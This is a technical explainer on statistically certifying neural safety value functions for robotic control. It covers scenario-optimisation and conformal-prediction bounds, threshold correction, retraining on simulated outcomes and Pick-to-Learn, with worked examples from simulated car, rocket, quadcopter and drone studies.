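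$$P(\text{the algorithm returns a bad set})\le M(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With 75,683 samples, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ is about $1.3\times10^{-33}$. Four rounds raise the bound to about $5\times10^{-33}$, far below the $10^{-16}$ that Lin and Bansal promised. The algorithm could run for more than $10^{16}$ rounds before the bound reached that level. The extra rounds don't break the guarantee here because the formula for $N$ gives more samples than the guarantee needs.

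Someone who used the smaller sample size would have to allow for the rounds explicitly. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a rule for algorithms of this type with no limit on the number of rounds. If the algorithm stops only after a round without failures, round $k$ needs

$$N_k=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{6\beta}$$

samples. For Lin and Bansal's parameters, this is 37,340 in the first round and 40,112 in the fourth. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, derive a similar rule for a fixed maximum number of rounds, and their sample size also grows only with the logarithm of the round number.

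Both rules require new samples in every round. If Lin and Bansal's algorithm reused the states from its first round, the second round would always pass, because the threshold would already exclude every failure among them.

### What the guarantee covers

Lin and Bansal state the theorem as a limit on the share of accepted states from which even the best policy would fail. Their proof establishes the same limit for failures of the policy in use, so it bounds false successes directly.

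The violation rate is a share of the accepted set's volume, but a machine does not visit all parts of that set equally often. If its task keeps it in a region that makes up a thousandth of the volume, every state in that region could be a false success without violating a guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.001$. To bound the failure rate in operation, an engineer would have to sample states in proportion to how often the machine visits them, which requires knowing how the machine will be used.

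The guarantee also covers only failures that occur in the simulator and within the time horizon for which DeepReach computed the value. It therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy, as an on-board check does. Lin and Bansal's simulations included no disturbances such as wind, and they left worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Results for cars and a rocket

Lin and Bansal tested the method on five networks, all in simulation. After correcting four of them, they drew another million states from the accepted set and counted how many failed.

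| System | State variables | Threshold $\hat\delta$ | Loss of accepted set | Failures per million after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a circle, undertrained network | 3 | 0.3728 | not reported | 3 |
| Car avoiding a circle, well-trained network | 3 | −0.0016 | 0% | 32 |
| Car reaching a circle | 3 | not reported | 10% | not reported |
| Three vehicles avoiding each other | 9 | not reported | 26% | 5 |
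| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | not reported | not reported | 5 |

In the avoidance tests, the car moved at a constant 0.6 metres per second and had to steer around a circle of radius 25 centimetres. Lin and Bansal stopped training one network after 8,000 passes instead of the usual 100,000, to see whether the method could repair a poor solution. After four rounds, the threshold was 0.3728. The margin here is the distance in metres to the edge of the circle, so the network had predicted a clearance of 37 centimetres for a run in which the car hit the circle. In the plotted parts of the state space, the corrected accepted set lay entirely inside the true safe set from the grid solution.

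For the well-trained network, the threshold was slightly negative, so the correction enlarged the accepted set, but by too little to show at the reported precision. The higher rate of 32 per million does not mean that this network was worse than the undertrained one, because each has its own threshold. The final rate depends partly on how close the highest-valued sampled failure happened to be to the true maximum.

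The three vehicles had the same speed and turning limits as the single car, and any two coming within 25 centimetres of each other counted as a collision. One policy steered all three, so they cooperated to avoid collisions and faced no opponent. The correction removed 26% of the accepted set. Lin and Bansal took this larger loss as a sign that the network was less accurate in higher dimensions.

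The target in the rocket test restricts only the rocket's position, so a rocket that enters the landing zone too fast or upside down counts as a success. The 5 failures per million are therefore failures to reach the zone, and the test does not show how often the rocket would land safely.

All four measured rates are far below the 1,000 per million that the guarantee allows, mainly because the guarantee uses an extremely high confidence level. At an ordinary confidence level of 95%, a single test of 75,683 states without a failure would already limit the rate to about 40 per million. Such a test would not show that the rate is zero, because a set with 32 failing states per million would pass it about 9% of the time.

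### How much the correction reduced false successes

Lin and Bansal do not report the false-success rate before correction for any of the systems, so the size of the reduction is unknown. For the three vehicles, a histogram shows that the original accepted set contained states that led to collisions, but they give no percentage.

The other figures put upper limits on the missing rates in two cases. The correction for the three vehicles removed 26% of the accepted set and left almost no failures in the rest, so at most about 26% of the original set were false successes. The true share may have been much smaller, because the correction also discards every safe state whose learned value is at or below the threshold. The well-trained car's corrected set contains the whole original set and is almost the same size, so its original rate was at most about 32 per million, allowing for sampling error.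 In that case the correction did not reduce false successes, but it did confirm that the network was already good.

Lin and Bansal could have obtained the missing rates without running more simulations. The first round samples the whole state space, so the share of sampled states with positive values that failed is an estimate of the false-success rate at a threshold of zero.

### Why one bad region raises the threshold everywhere

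The undertrained car network made most of its dangerous errors at headings near π, where the car points in the negative horizontal direction. Headings of π and −π are the same direction, and Lin and Bansal trained the better network to account for this. The undertrained network's errors near π may therefore come partly from treating the two headings as different, as well as from its short training. It was nearly accurate at the other headings they plotted, but the correction shrank the accepted set there too, because the same threshold applies to every state.

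In the braking-car example, suppose the network is exact at 20 metres per second but overestimates the value by 20 metres at 30 metres per second, where the car needs 90 metres to stop. If the car is 90 metres from the wall at that higher speed, it touches the wall and the true value is zero, but the network outputs +20. The threshold must therefore be at least 20 to reject this state. At 20 metres per second, where the network is exact, the filter now rejects the car until it is more than 60 metres from the wall, although 40 metres is enough to stop.

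The algorithm raises the threshold above the highest learned value among the failing states it samples, so the size of a failing region makes no difference once a sample lands in it. If one ten-thousandth of the accepted set fails, a round of 75,683 samples will contain seven or eight failing states on average, and the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 2,000. The guarantee would allow ten times as many failures, but the algorithm raises the threshold anyway. If one of the sampled failures has a very high learned value, almost nothing may be left of the accepted set.

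Lin and Bansal suggested using $\delta$ to compare networks when no exact solution is available. On the car, it clearly separated the undertrained network from the well-trained one. But it measures only the worst error, so a network that is accurate almost everywhere can score badly because of one small region. They also tried a correction that varied by region, which kept more of the safe states for the undertrained car network.

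A larger sample strengthens the guarantee, but it also includes rarer failures, which push the threshold higher and shrink the accepted set further. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, acknowledged that the earlier method was highly sensitive to such outliers. On a network for the three vehicles, the earlier method could certify a safe volume of only 0.56, compared with 0.81 for a method that tolerates some failures in the sample but gives a weaker guarantee.

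## Bounding the failure rate when some sampled failures remain

With the iterative algorithm, a single outlier can remove a large part of the accepted set. In their 2024 follow-up paper, Lin and Bansal keep the threshold fixed instead of raising it after each failure. They count the failures in the sample and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. An engineer can then choose a threshold that leaves a few failures, provided the resulting rate is acceptable.

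### From a count of failures to a bound

The test draws $N$ states independently from the accepted set and simulates the policy from each. Suppose $k$ of the runs fail. For a chosen confidence parameter $\beta$, the bound on the violation rate is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if exactly a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted set fails. If the true share were larger, seeing so few failures would be even less likely. So either the true share is at most $\varepsilon$, or the sample contained unusually few failures, which happens with probability at most $\beta$.

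If no run fails, the sum has only one term and the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$, as in the iterative algorithm. For 1,000 runs and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is then $\varepsilon=1-0.05^{1/1000}$, or about 0.3%. One failure raises it to 0.47%, and ten failures raise it to 1.7%, compared with an observed rate of 1%.

Lin and Bansal give a much larger example, from a network for three vehicles that must avoid each other. They simulated 3,684,118 states from one accepted set and found 731 failures, so 99.980% of the sampled states were safe. At 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the whole set is safe. With this many samples, raising the confidence to near certainty ($\beta=10^{-16}$) lowers that bound only to about 99.973%.

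The sample size is the smallest that would certify 99.999% safety at $\beta=10^{-16}$ if no samples failed. Because 731 failed, the guarantee drops to about 99.973%.

### How much safe volume the weaker guarantee buys

Lin and Bansal increased the certified safe volume for the three vehicles by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81, by accepting a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999%. This change raised the permitted failure rate 26-fold, from 10 to 260 per million.

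The added states are still mostly safe. The larger set contains the smaller one, and the failing states in the larger set take up at most $0.81\times0.00026$, or about 0.0002, of the state space. Even if all of them are among the added states, which take up 0.25 of the state space, they make up less than 0.1% of that added volume.

When the test tolerates some failures, running more simulations no longer shrinks the accepted set. A larger sample brings the bound closer to the true failure rate, so an engineer can certify the same set at a higher safety level or a larger set at the same level. Lin and Bansal required 99.968% safety and found that the certified volume grew with the number of simulations, then levelled off. At that point, errors in the learned value function limit the volume, and certifying a larger one requires a more accurate function, such as one retrained on simulated outcomes.

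### The same bound from conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal derive the binomial condition in two ways. One uses a version of the scenario approach that allows $k$ of the sampled constraints to be discarded. Each simulated run has an outcome value $V^{\pi}(s_i)$, which is negative or zero if the policy fails. The optimisation problem is to find the largest number $m$ that no outcome falls below. After the $k$ failures are discarded, $m$ is the smallest outcome among the successes. The scenario theorem then bounds the share of the accepted set with outcomes below $m$, which includes every failing state. Because $m$ is the only variable in the optimisation, the theorem's condition is exactly the binomial sum above.

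The other derivation uses split conformal prediction, which turns a predictor's errors on a calibration set into a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. "Split" means that the calibration cases are not used in training. The method needs no assumption about the network's accuracy or the distribution of its errors, but the new case must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

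It rests on a simple argument about ranks. Suppose four calibration states have outcome values of −1, 2, 5 and 9 metres, and someone draws a fifth state in the same way. Nothing distinguishes the fifth state from the others in advance, so its outcome is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking. The probability that it lies above the second-lowest calibration value, the 2, is therefore 3/5. With $N$ calibration states, ignoring ties, the probability that a new outcome exceeds the $j$-th smallest is

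$$\frac{N+1-j}{N+1}$$

If $k$ calibration states fail, the smallest success ranks $k+1$ from the bottom. A new state therefore succeeds with probability at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$, which is close to the share of successes in the sample.

This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn. To see how much the result varies between them, let $U_i$ be the share of the accepted set with outcomes lower than that of sample $i$. Since the samples are random, each $U_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $W$ be the $(k+1)$-th smallest of these shares, which is the share of the accepted set below the smallest sampled success. $W$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ exactly when at most $k$ of the $U_i$ are $\varepsilon$ or less. Each $U_i$ falls in that range with probability $\varepsilon$, so

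$$P(W>\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

This is the same sum as before, which is why the two derivations give the same bound. If one differentiates it with respect to $\varepsilon$, all but one of the terms cancel, and the probability density of $W$ is

$$(N-k)\binom{N}{k}\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k-1}$$

$W$ has the density of a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Specifically, $W$ follows Beta$(k+1,\,N-k)$, so the remaining share, $1-W$, in which every state is safe, follows Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$. The average of $1-W$ is $(N-k)/(N+1)$, as in the rank argument. For 731 failures, the average is 99.980%, and a tenth of the distribution lies below 99.979%.

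An average guarantee and a high-confidence guarantee can differ greatly when samples are few. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares the two by estimating the region that a chaotic oscillator can reach, allowing 5% of cases to fall outside it. With 1,047 samples, the conformal rule, which aims at 5% on average, leaves 51 outside. In nearly half of all sets of 1,047 samples, the true share outside would be more than 5%. The scenario rule with $\beta=10^{-9}$ leaves out only 6. With 72,347 samples, the two regions are nearly identical.

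### Choosing after seeing the failures

Both derivations have a gap. The Beta distribution holds when $k$ is fixed before sampling, but Lin and Bansal set $k$ to the number of failures they observed. Dietrich and colleagues call this use of conformal prediction incorrect. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) point out that the scenario theorem also requires the number of discarded samples to be fixed in advance. In addition, the safe share of a given accepted set is fixed, though unknown, so strictly speaking it has no distribution.

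The bound is still correct. Dietrich and colleagues obtain the same formula from the holdout method, which tests a finished set on fresh samples and is valid for any number of failures. Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $\varepsilon(k)$ the bound that the formula gives after $k$ failures. Let $k^*$ be the largest count for which $\varepsilon(k^*)$ is below $p$. Since $\varepsilon(k)$ rises with $k$, the bound is wrong only when there are $k^*$ or fewer failures. By the definition of the bound, the probability of this is at most $\beta$.

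An engineer who prefers the conformal derivation can make it valid for every possible count at once by replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/(N+1)$. In tests by Dietrich and colleagues, the change raised the average bound from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 samples and from 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000. For the 731 failures, the same change would lower the certified safe share from about 99.973% to 99.972%.

The holdout argument requires an accepted set that was fixed before the test, so it does not cover a threshold chosen after seeing the counts. If an engineer calculates the bound for many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold may look good partly because of luck. The engineer can correct for this by testing the chosen set on fresh samples or by dividing $\beta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates and 1,000 runs for each, this division raises the bound for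 a test without failures from 0.3% to 0.6%, still with 95% confidence.

When $\beta$ is very small, the probability of a false guarantee stays tiny after this correction. Even if Lin and Bansal had chosen their larger set from a million candidates, that probability would have been at most $10^{-10}$.

In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the conformal check to choose thresholds for three simulated systems. They trained their networks on a differential equation, as in DeepReach, but gave each network a cost budget as an extra input. A positive value predicts that the policy will avoid failure and stay within the budget, so the check counts exceeding the budget as a failure. For each system they used 300,000 samples and $\beta=10^{-10}$.

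| System | State variables | Required success rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat avoiding two boulders | 2 | 99.9% | 0 |
| Vehicle following a target among five obstacles | 8 | 99% | 0.04 |
| Five agents avoiding each other | 20 | 99.9% | 0.09 |

The boat's network may still have made errors at a threshold of zero, because with these settings the check allows almost 200 failures among the 300,000 samples, or about 0.065%. The vehicle's network was less accurate, since it needed a higher threshold even though the required success rate was lower. If the search returned the lowest threshold that passed, about 0.9% or more of the states accepted at a threshold of zero must have failed. Tayal and colleagues do not report the actual rate before correction.

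The published algorithm tries several thresholds without stating a correction, which matters little at $\beta=10^{-10}$. The sampling matters more, because the algorithm draws its states only once, from the set at a threshold of zero. A higher threshold leaves fewer of these states in the accepted set, and the bound has to use the smaller number.

The corrected controllers stayed safe in every reported test run on all three systems. A planner that only penalised collisions stayed safe in 89%, 72% and 90% of runs. This compares different controllers, so it does not measure how many failures the raised threshold prevented.

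### What a rate for a whole region leaves open

A 99.974% guarantee means that a randomly drawn accepted state has a 99.974% chance of being safe. It does not describe the policy's chance of success from each accepted state, because in a simulator without randomness, the policy either always succeeds from a given state or always fails.

As with the iterative algorithm, the failing states may lie close together. With an overall violation rate of 0.026%, a region that makes up a hundredth of the accepted set could have a violation rate of 2.6%. An engineer who cares about a particular region, such as the states at high speed, has to sample it separately and calculate a bound for it.

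Lin and Bansal's theorem allows the samples to come from any distribution over the accepted set, not just a uniform one, and the bound then holds for states drawn from that distribution. If the machine visits every part of the set at most $c$ times as often as the test did, its failure rate is at most $c\,\varepsilon$. With $c=100$, a bound of 0.026% becomes 2.6%. If the machine visits states that the test could never have drawn, there is no such bound.

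This is especially a problem for safety filters, because the fallback policy usually takes over near the edge of the accepted set. The network's errors are most likely to matter there, but a uniform sample may contain few states near the edge. A more relevant test would run the task policy with the filter in simulation, record the states in which the filter takes over, and check whether the fallback policy succeeds from them. The result would hold only for that task policy and similar surroundings. Some conformal methods instead keep adjusting the threshold while the machine operates.

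### Bounding the share of failing states that the filter accepts

The guarantees so far limit the fraction of accepted states that fail, but not the fraction of failing states that the filter accepts. These fractions are very different when failures are rare. For example, if only 0.02% of all states fail, a filter that accepts every state satisfies a limit of 0.026% but prevents no failures.

Conformal prediction can also bound the miss rate, the share of failing states that the filter accepts. For this, the calibration set contains only states from which the policy failed. Let $N$ now be the number of these states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted miss rate. The engineer sorts their learned values from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the value in place

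$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 failing states and a limit of 5%, this is place 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest learned value among the failures. By the rank argument, the learned value of a new failing state is equally likely to take any of 100 places. It lies above the threshold in five of them, so the filter accepts the state with a probability of 5%.

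Four of the 99 known failures also lie above this threshold. A threshold that rejects all 99 would limit the miss rate to 1%, the lowest limit that 99 failures can support. In general, $N$ known failures cannot support a limit below $1/(N+1)$, so a low miss rate is hard to guarantee for a policy that rarely fails.

The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 failures, the true miss rate follows Beta(5, 95) and has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the engineer has to raise the threshold to the second-highest value among those failures, which leaves only one known failure above it.

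The guarantee holds even if the network is useless, but the threshold then produces many false failures. If the learned values were unrelated to the outcomes, a threshold that rejected 95% of failing states would also reject about 95% of safe ones.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calibration in a warning system for robots. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The system then gives a warning if the robot's current state is too close to these failures relative to states from safe runs. It uses distances instead of a learned value function, but the rank argument is the same.

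Failures were scarce, so Feldman and colleagues wanted to use every one for both building and calibrating the system. Split conformal prediction does not allow this, so they used full conformal prediction, which compares each failure with all the others in turn. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/26, or about 4%. If they had kept only 10 for calibration, that rate would have been 1/11, or about 9%.

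The guarantee covers a whole run, even though the system checks the robot repeatedly. Each unsafe run adds one state to the calibration set, the state where the person stopped the run. The system can miss a new unsafe run only if it gives no warning at the run's final state, and earlier checks can only add warnings. Some of those added warnings may be false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit.

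In a simulated test, a quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights among obstacles that its policy had no information about. Feldman and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 20%, so the share of flights that crash without a warning should be at most 20% of 52%, or about 10%. When each warning ended the flight, crashes fell to 4%, or 2 of 50 test flights. By the binomial formula, 2 failures in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Results from a larger set of simulations, with 20 newly calibrated systems and 500 test flights, were also consistent with the guarantee. Stopping flights improved safety but reduced task completion, because a flight that ends early does not reach its goal.

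Feldman and colleagues therefore also tried to keep the quadcopter flying. In one version, the original policy stayed in control until its planned path entered the suspected unsafe region. A backup policy then steered towards the path of an earlier safe flight. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the crash rate fell from 52% to 6%. In another version, the original policy had to plan around the suspected region at all times, and it still crashed in 36% of flights.

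The difference comes from the states the quadcopter visited. Until the first warning, the version with the backup flew exactly as it had when the failures were collected, so the calibration still applied. The constrained policy flew differently from the start. Feldman and colleagues explain that it tended to stay near the edges of the suspected region, where crashes were more likely. In repeated tests, lowering the permitted miss rate did not reduce the constrained policy's crash rate.

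## Correcting the predicted boundary with simulated outcomes

A threshold accepts the states with the highest learned values. Raising it shrinks the accepted set but can't change how the states are ranked. If a failing state has a higher learned value than a succeeding one, every threshold that accepts the succeeding state also accepts the failing one.

Take again the braking car whose network is exact at 20 metres per second but 20 metres too optimistic at 30. Here are five states, sorted by learned value:

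| Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Learned value | True value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 115 | +45 | +25 | succeeds |
| 20 | 65 | +25 | +25 | succeeds |
| 30 | 85 | +15 | −5 | fails |
| 20 | 50 | +10 | +10 | succeeds |
| 20 | 45 | +5 | +5 | succeeds |

A threshold of zero accepts all five states, including the one that fails. Raising the threshold to 15 rejects that state, but also rejects two from which the car would have stopped in time. No threshold accepts all four good states and rejects the failing one, and rescaling the network's output doesn't help if it keeps the states in the same order.

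Sorting by true value would put the failing state last, and a threshold of zero would then classify every state correctly. Lin and Bansal point out in their follow-up paper that, for a given policy, no ranking is better than one based on the outcomes of the policy's own runs, and the states with positive outcomes form the largest set that can be accepted without false successes. Simulating every state is impossible, but a sample of simulated outcomes can bring the learned ranking closer to the ranking by true outcomes.

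### A separate threshold for each group of states

One remedy is to divide the states into groups and find a threshold for each. In the example, a threshold of 15 at 30 metres per second and zero at 20 accepts the four good states and rejects the bad one. If $g(s)$ is the group that contains state $s$, the filter accepts the state when

$$\tilde V(s)>\delta_{g(s)}$$

The difficulty is choosing the groups. Speed is an obvious choice here only because all the errors in the example occur at one speed. With nine state variables, an engineer will rarely know in advance where the errors are.

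In their 2022 paper, Lin and Bansal used a second, smaller network to group states. They trained it on a million random states to predict the worst margin the policy would reach when run from each one, which took an hour on a standard graphics card. They then grouped states by dividing the network's predictions into ten ranges, and ran the iterative threshold algorithm on each group separately. They tried this on the undertrained car network, whose dangerous errors were mostly in states with headings near π, and expected those states to fall into the group with the worst predictions.

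The certified safe volume was 35% larger than with a single threshold. The gain came mainly at headings where the original network was nearly accurate.

This is safe even if the smaller network is inaccurate. If it puts a state in the wrong group, that group's threshold may be higher than necessary, but the simulated runs still test the group. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted states in each group fail, the same limit holds for all the groups together. Each of the ten tests can be wrong with probability $\beta$, so the combined guarantee fails with probability at most $10\beta$, which is $10^{-15}$ for $\beta=10^{-16}$. The guarantee is also slightly stronger than before, because it limits failures within each group, so the failing states can't all lie in one small group.

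Using a separate threshold for each group requires more simulation. With 75,683 runs per round and four rounds per group, ten groups would take about 3 million runs, compared with about 303,000 for a single threshold. Neither figure includes the million training runs.

This method recovers safe volume while keeping the same limit on failures. Lin and Bansal don't report how many states in the enlarged set fail, so the rate may have risen from the 3 per million they measured with a single threshold. The test was also favourable because the car has only three state variables and the network's errors were concentrated in one region. Lin and Bansal noted that the gain depends heavily on the choice of groups, and they used a single threshold for their other systems.

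### Retraining the network on simulated outcomes

The smaller network predicted outcomes, but it only sorted states into groups. In their follow-up paper, Lin and Bansal instead retrained the value network itself to predict the outcomes. They sampled $n$ states, simulated the policy from each, and continued training the DeepReach network with the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(\tilde V(s_i)-V^{\pi}(s_i)\big)^2$$

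The weight $w_i$ is 0.001 if the network's value is too low and 1 if it is too high. An optimistic error of 1 metre therefore counts as much as a cautious error of about 32 metres.

The weight matters when the network can't fit every outcome. Suppose it has to give two neighbouring states the same value, and the policy's runs from them have worst margins of −1 and +9. With equal weights, the best common value is +4, and a threshold of zero accepts both states. With a weight of 0.001 for cautious errors, the best value is −0.99, and the same threshold rejects both.

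A loss biased towards caution can enlarge the accepted set, because the threshold is set after training and can be lowered if training reduces the learned values of failing states. If a network underestimates every value by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount leaves the accepted set unchanged.

To avoid overfitting, Lin and Bansal simulated a separate validation set. For each version of the network, they found the highest value it gave to any validation state that failed, and they kept the version for which this value was lowest. They treat this value as a proxy for the safe volume they could recover. The proxy is rough because a version can also reduce it by lowering all its values, which doesn't change how it ranks the states.

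The retrained network should be used only to evaluate states. The policy must still come from the original DeepReach network, because the simulated outcomes came from that policy. Taking actions from the retrained network would create a new policy, which would need new simulations.

Lin and Bansal compared the original and retrained networks on three simulated systems. For each network, they used the binomial bound that allows some sampled failures to look for an accepted set in which at most 0.01% of states fail, with $\beta=10^{-16}$.

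| System | State variables | Safe volume, original network | Safe volume, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles avoiding each other | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The volume for the three vehicles rose by only 2.3%. The largest visible change came where the third vehicle was between the other two. Lin and Bansal think safety is harder to learn in that situation.

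In the rocket test, the volume rose by almost 10% because, from many of the recovered states, the rocket reaches the target only after leaving the region of the state space in which DeepReach was trained. DeepReach computes a state's value from the values of later states, so it had no sound basis for judging these runs. A simulation can follow the rocket past the edge of the region to the outcome. A grid solution confined to the same region would have the same problem as DeepReach. The target in this test has no lower limit on height and the simulation has no ground, so some of the recovered runs may pass below the level of the landing zone, which a real rocket could not do.

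The test with no-go zones rules out such runs. The rocket had to reach the landing zone without dropping below it or entering forbidden airspace 100 metres high and 10 metres wide to the left of the zone. With the original network, no threshold gave an accepted set that met the 0.01% limit, because even some states with the highest values failed. After retraining, Lin and Bansal could certify 19% of the state space.

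Retraining recovered safe volume in all three cases, but the permitted failure rate stayed at 0.01%, so the results don't show a lower rate of false successes. The same improvement in ranking could also reduce false successes at a fixed volume, but Lin and Bansal report only the volumes, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Why the retrained function needs a fresh test

The retrained network needs to be verified on new runs. Reusing the training runs would save a lot of computing but would not give a valid bound on its failure rate. Suppose that 0.1% of an accepted set fails, and an engineer trains the network on a million states from it, about 1,000 of which fail. A network with enough capacity could memorise those 1,000 states and give each a negative value without improving on any others. A test on the same million states would then find no failures among those still accepted. The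 binomial formula would give an upper bound below 0.0003% at 95% confidence, although the true failure rate would still be about 0.1%.

The formula fails here because training made the accepted set depend on the sampled states. The accepted set also depends on the validation set, which was used to choose which version of the network to keep.

Dividing $\beta$ by the number of candidates works for a choice among 20 thresholds, but here the candidates are all the networks that training could have produced, which are far too many. The practical answer is to finish training, freeze the network and then simulate new states. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) combines such a holdout test with the scenario approach for sets estimated from data.

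A fresh test needs many runs if the limit is strict. A violation rate limit of 0.01% with $\beta=10^{-16}$ requires about 368,000 runs, even if none of them fails. That is manageable for a simple simulator, but not if a run takes minutes or happens on a real machine.

### Learning from a few states and testing on the rest

*Pick-to-Learn*, an algorithm from statistical learning theory, allows training and testing on the same data. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023) designed it in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* as a loop around any learning method. It starts with an initial function and $N$ random data points with known correct answers. In each round it finds the unused point on which the current function does worst, adds that point to the training set and trains again. It stops when the function is good enough on every unused point.

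If the learner needed only 20 of 1,000 points to get the other 980 right, those 980 serve as a kind of test. They are weaker evidence than 980 fresh points because the algorithm chose which ones to leave out, but this choice matters less when the algorithm picks fewer points to learn from.

The number of picked points, $k$, therefore determines the bound. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the limit on the error rate as the solution $\bar\varepsilon(k)$ of

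$$\frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}(1-\varepsilon)^{-(N-m)}=1$$

where $\beta_1$ is the probability that the bound is wrong. For 20 picks out of 1,000 and $\beta_1=10^{-4}$, the limit is about 4.8%. A separate test set of 1,000 points without an error would give 0.9%, but an engineer would have to keep all of those points out of training.

### Choosing which states to simulate

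For a safety value function, this loop has an obvious flaw. To find the state where the function does worst, one has to know the outcome for every state in the list, and so simulate them all. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, avoid this by estimating where the function is probably wrong and simulating only there. Let $h$ be the current value function. Their algorithm works as follows:

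1. Draw a list $D$ of random states from the whole state space, without simulating any of them. Draw a separate calibration set $C$ and simulate the policy from each of its states.
2. Estimate the error of $h$ at every unused state in $D$, using $C$ to calibrate the estimate.
3. Simulate the policy from the state with the highest estimate, add the result to the set $Q$ of picked states, and refit $h$ to $Q$.
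4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate is below 0.3 for every unused state.

The true error at a state is 1 if $h$ has the wrong sign there and 0 if it has the right one. False successes and false failures count equally. The estimate starts from a simple rule, that errors are most likely near the boundary:

$$a(s)=1-\frac{|h(s)|}{\max_{s'}|h(s')|}$$

The initial error estimate $a(s)$ is 1 where $h$ is zero and falls towards 0 far from the boundary. It is only a guess, so the algorithm enlarges it to $\hat e(s)=a(s)+0.1\,\lambda\,a(s)$. Conformal prediction uses the calibration set to choose the factor $\lambda$ so that $\hat e(s)$ is at least as large as the true error for a chosen share $1-\alpha$ of states.

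Retraining a neural network after each simulated run would be slow, so Deglurkar and colleagues represent $h$ as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to data. The Gaussian process starts with the network's values and adjusts them near states with known outcomes. This can move the boundary in one place without moving it elsewhere, whereas a threshold can only select one of the network's existing contours.

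Some states always lie close to the boundary, so $a$ would never fall below 0.3 everywhere and the loop would never end. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore shrink $a$ by 5% in every round. The formulas then imply that if $h$ has the right sign on enough of the calibration set, $\hat e$ is exactly twice $a$, so the loop can stop once $a$ is below 0.15, after about 37 rounds. It continues beyond that for as long as $h$ has the wrong sign on more than roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the calibration states.

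### How the guarantee survives active sampling

The binomial bound requires independent random samples, and states picked for their likely errors don't meet that requirement. The proof still works because the algorithm drew the whole list $D$ at random before it picked any states.

If we added one more random state to the list and its final estimate $\hat e$ were above 0.3, the algorithm would have picked it before stopping, so the set of picked states would have changed. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) gives an upper bound $\bar\varepsilon$ on the probability of such a change, which depends on how many states the algorithm picked. The probability that a new state's estimate is above 0.3 is therefore at most $\bar\varepsilon$.

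The function can still be wrong at a state where the estimate is low. Conformal prediction limits the probability of this to $\alpha+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a tolerance that allows for the finite size of the calibration set. The two limits add up to

$$P(h\text{ has the wrong sign at a random state})\le\bar\varepsilon(|Q|)+\alpha+\eta$$

This holds with a confidence of at least $1-\beta_1-\beta_2$, where $\beta_2$ is the probability that the calibration set was misleading.

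The experiments apply this with a small gap. The algorithm uses the same calibration set in every round and stops when the results on that set look good, so a lucky round is more likely to be the last. Deglurkar and colleagues consider this dependence weak because $h$ learns only from states in $D$. The gap can also be closed by adding up the risk over the maximum of 70 rounds, because $\lambda$ scales all the estimates equally in their experiments, so the calibration set affects when the loop stops but not which states it picks. The confidence then drops to $1-\beta_1-70\beta_2$, and keeping the original confidence would take a larger calibration set.

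### Results on a simulated drone race

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the 12-variable drone race of Li and colleagues, using the policy and value network from the same learning method. They varied only two, three or four of the variables and fixed the others. In one two-variable test the drone flew forward at a speed common in training, and in the other it was descending, which the network had probably seen less often. They ran each test with ten random seeds and compared the results with Lin and Bansal's two ways of setting a threshold, both of which sample states passively.

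Pick-to-Learn needed fewer simulated runs than every baseline except the failure-tolerant threshold with the smallest sample, which produced more false failures. The baselines could get one kind of error very low at the expense of the other, whereas Pick-to-Learn kept both fairly low. All the methods did worse on the descending drone, but the baselines had more trouble because the contours of an inaccurate network don't match the true boundary well.

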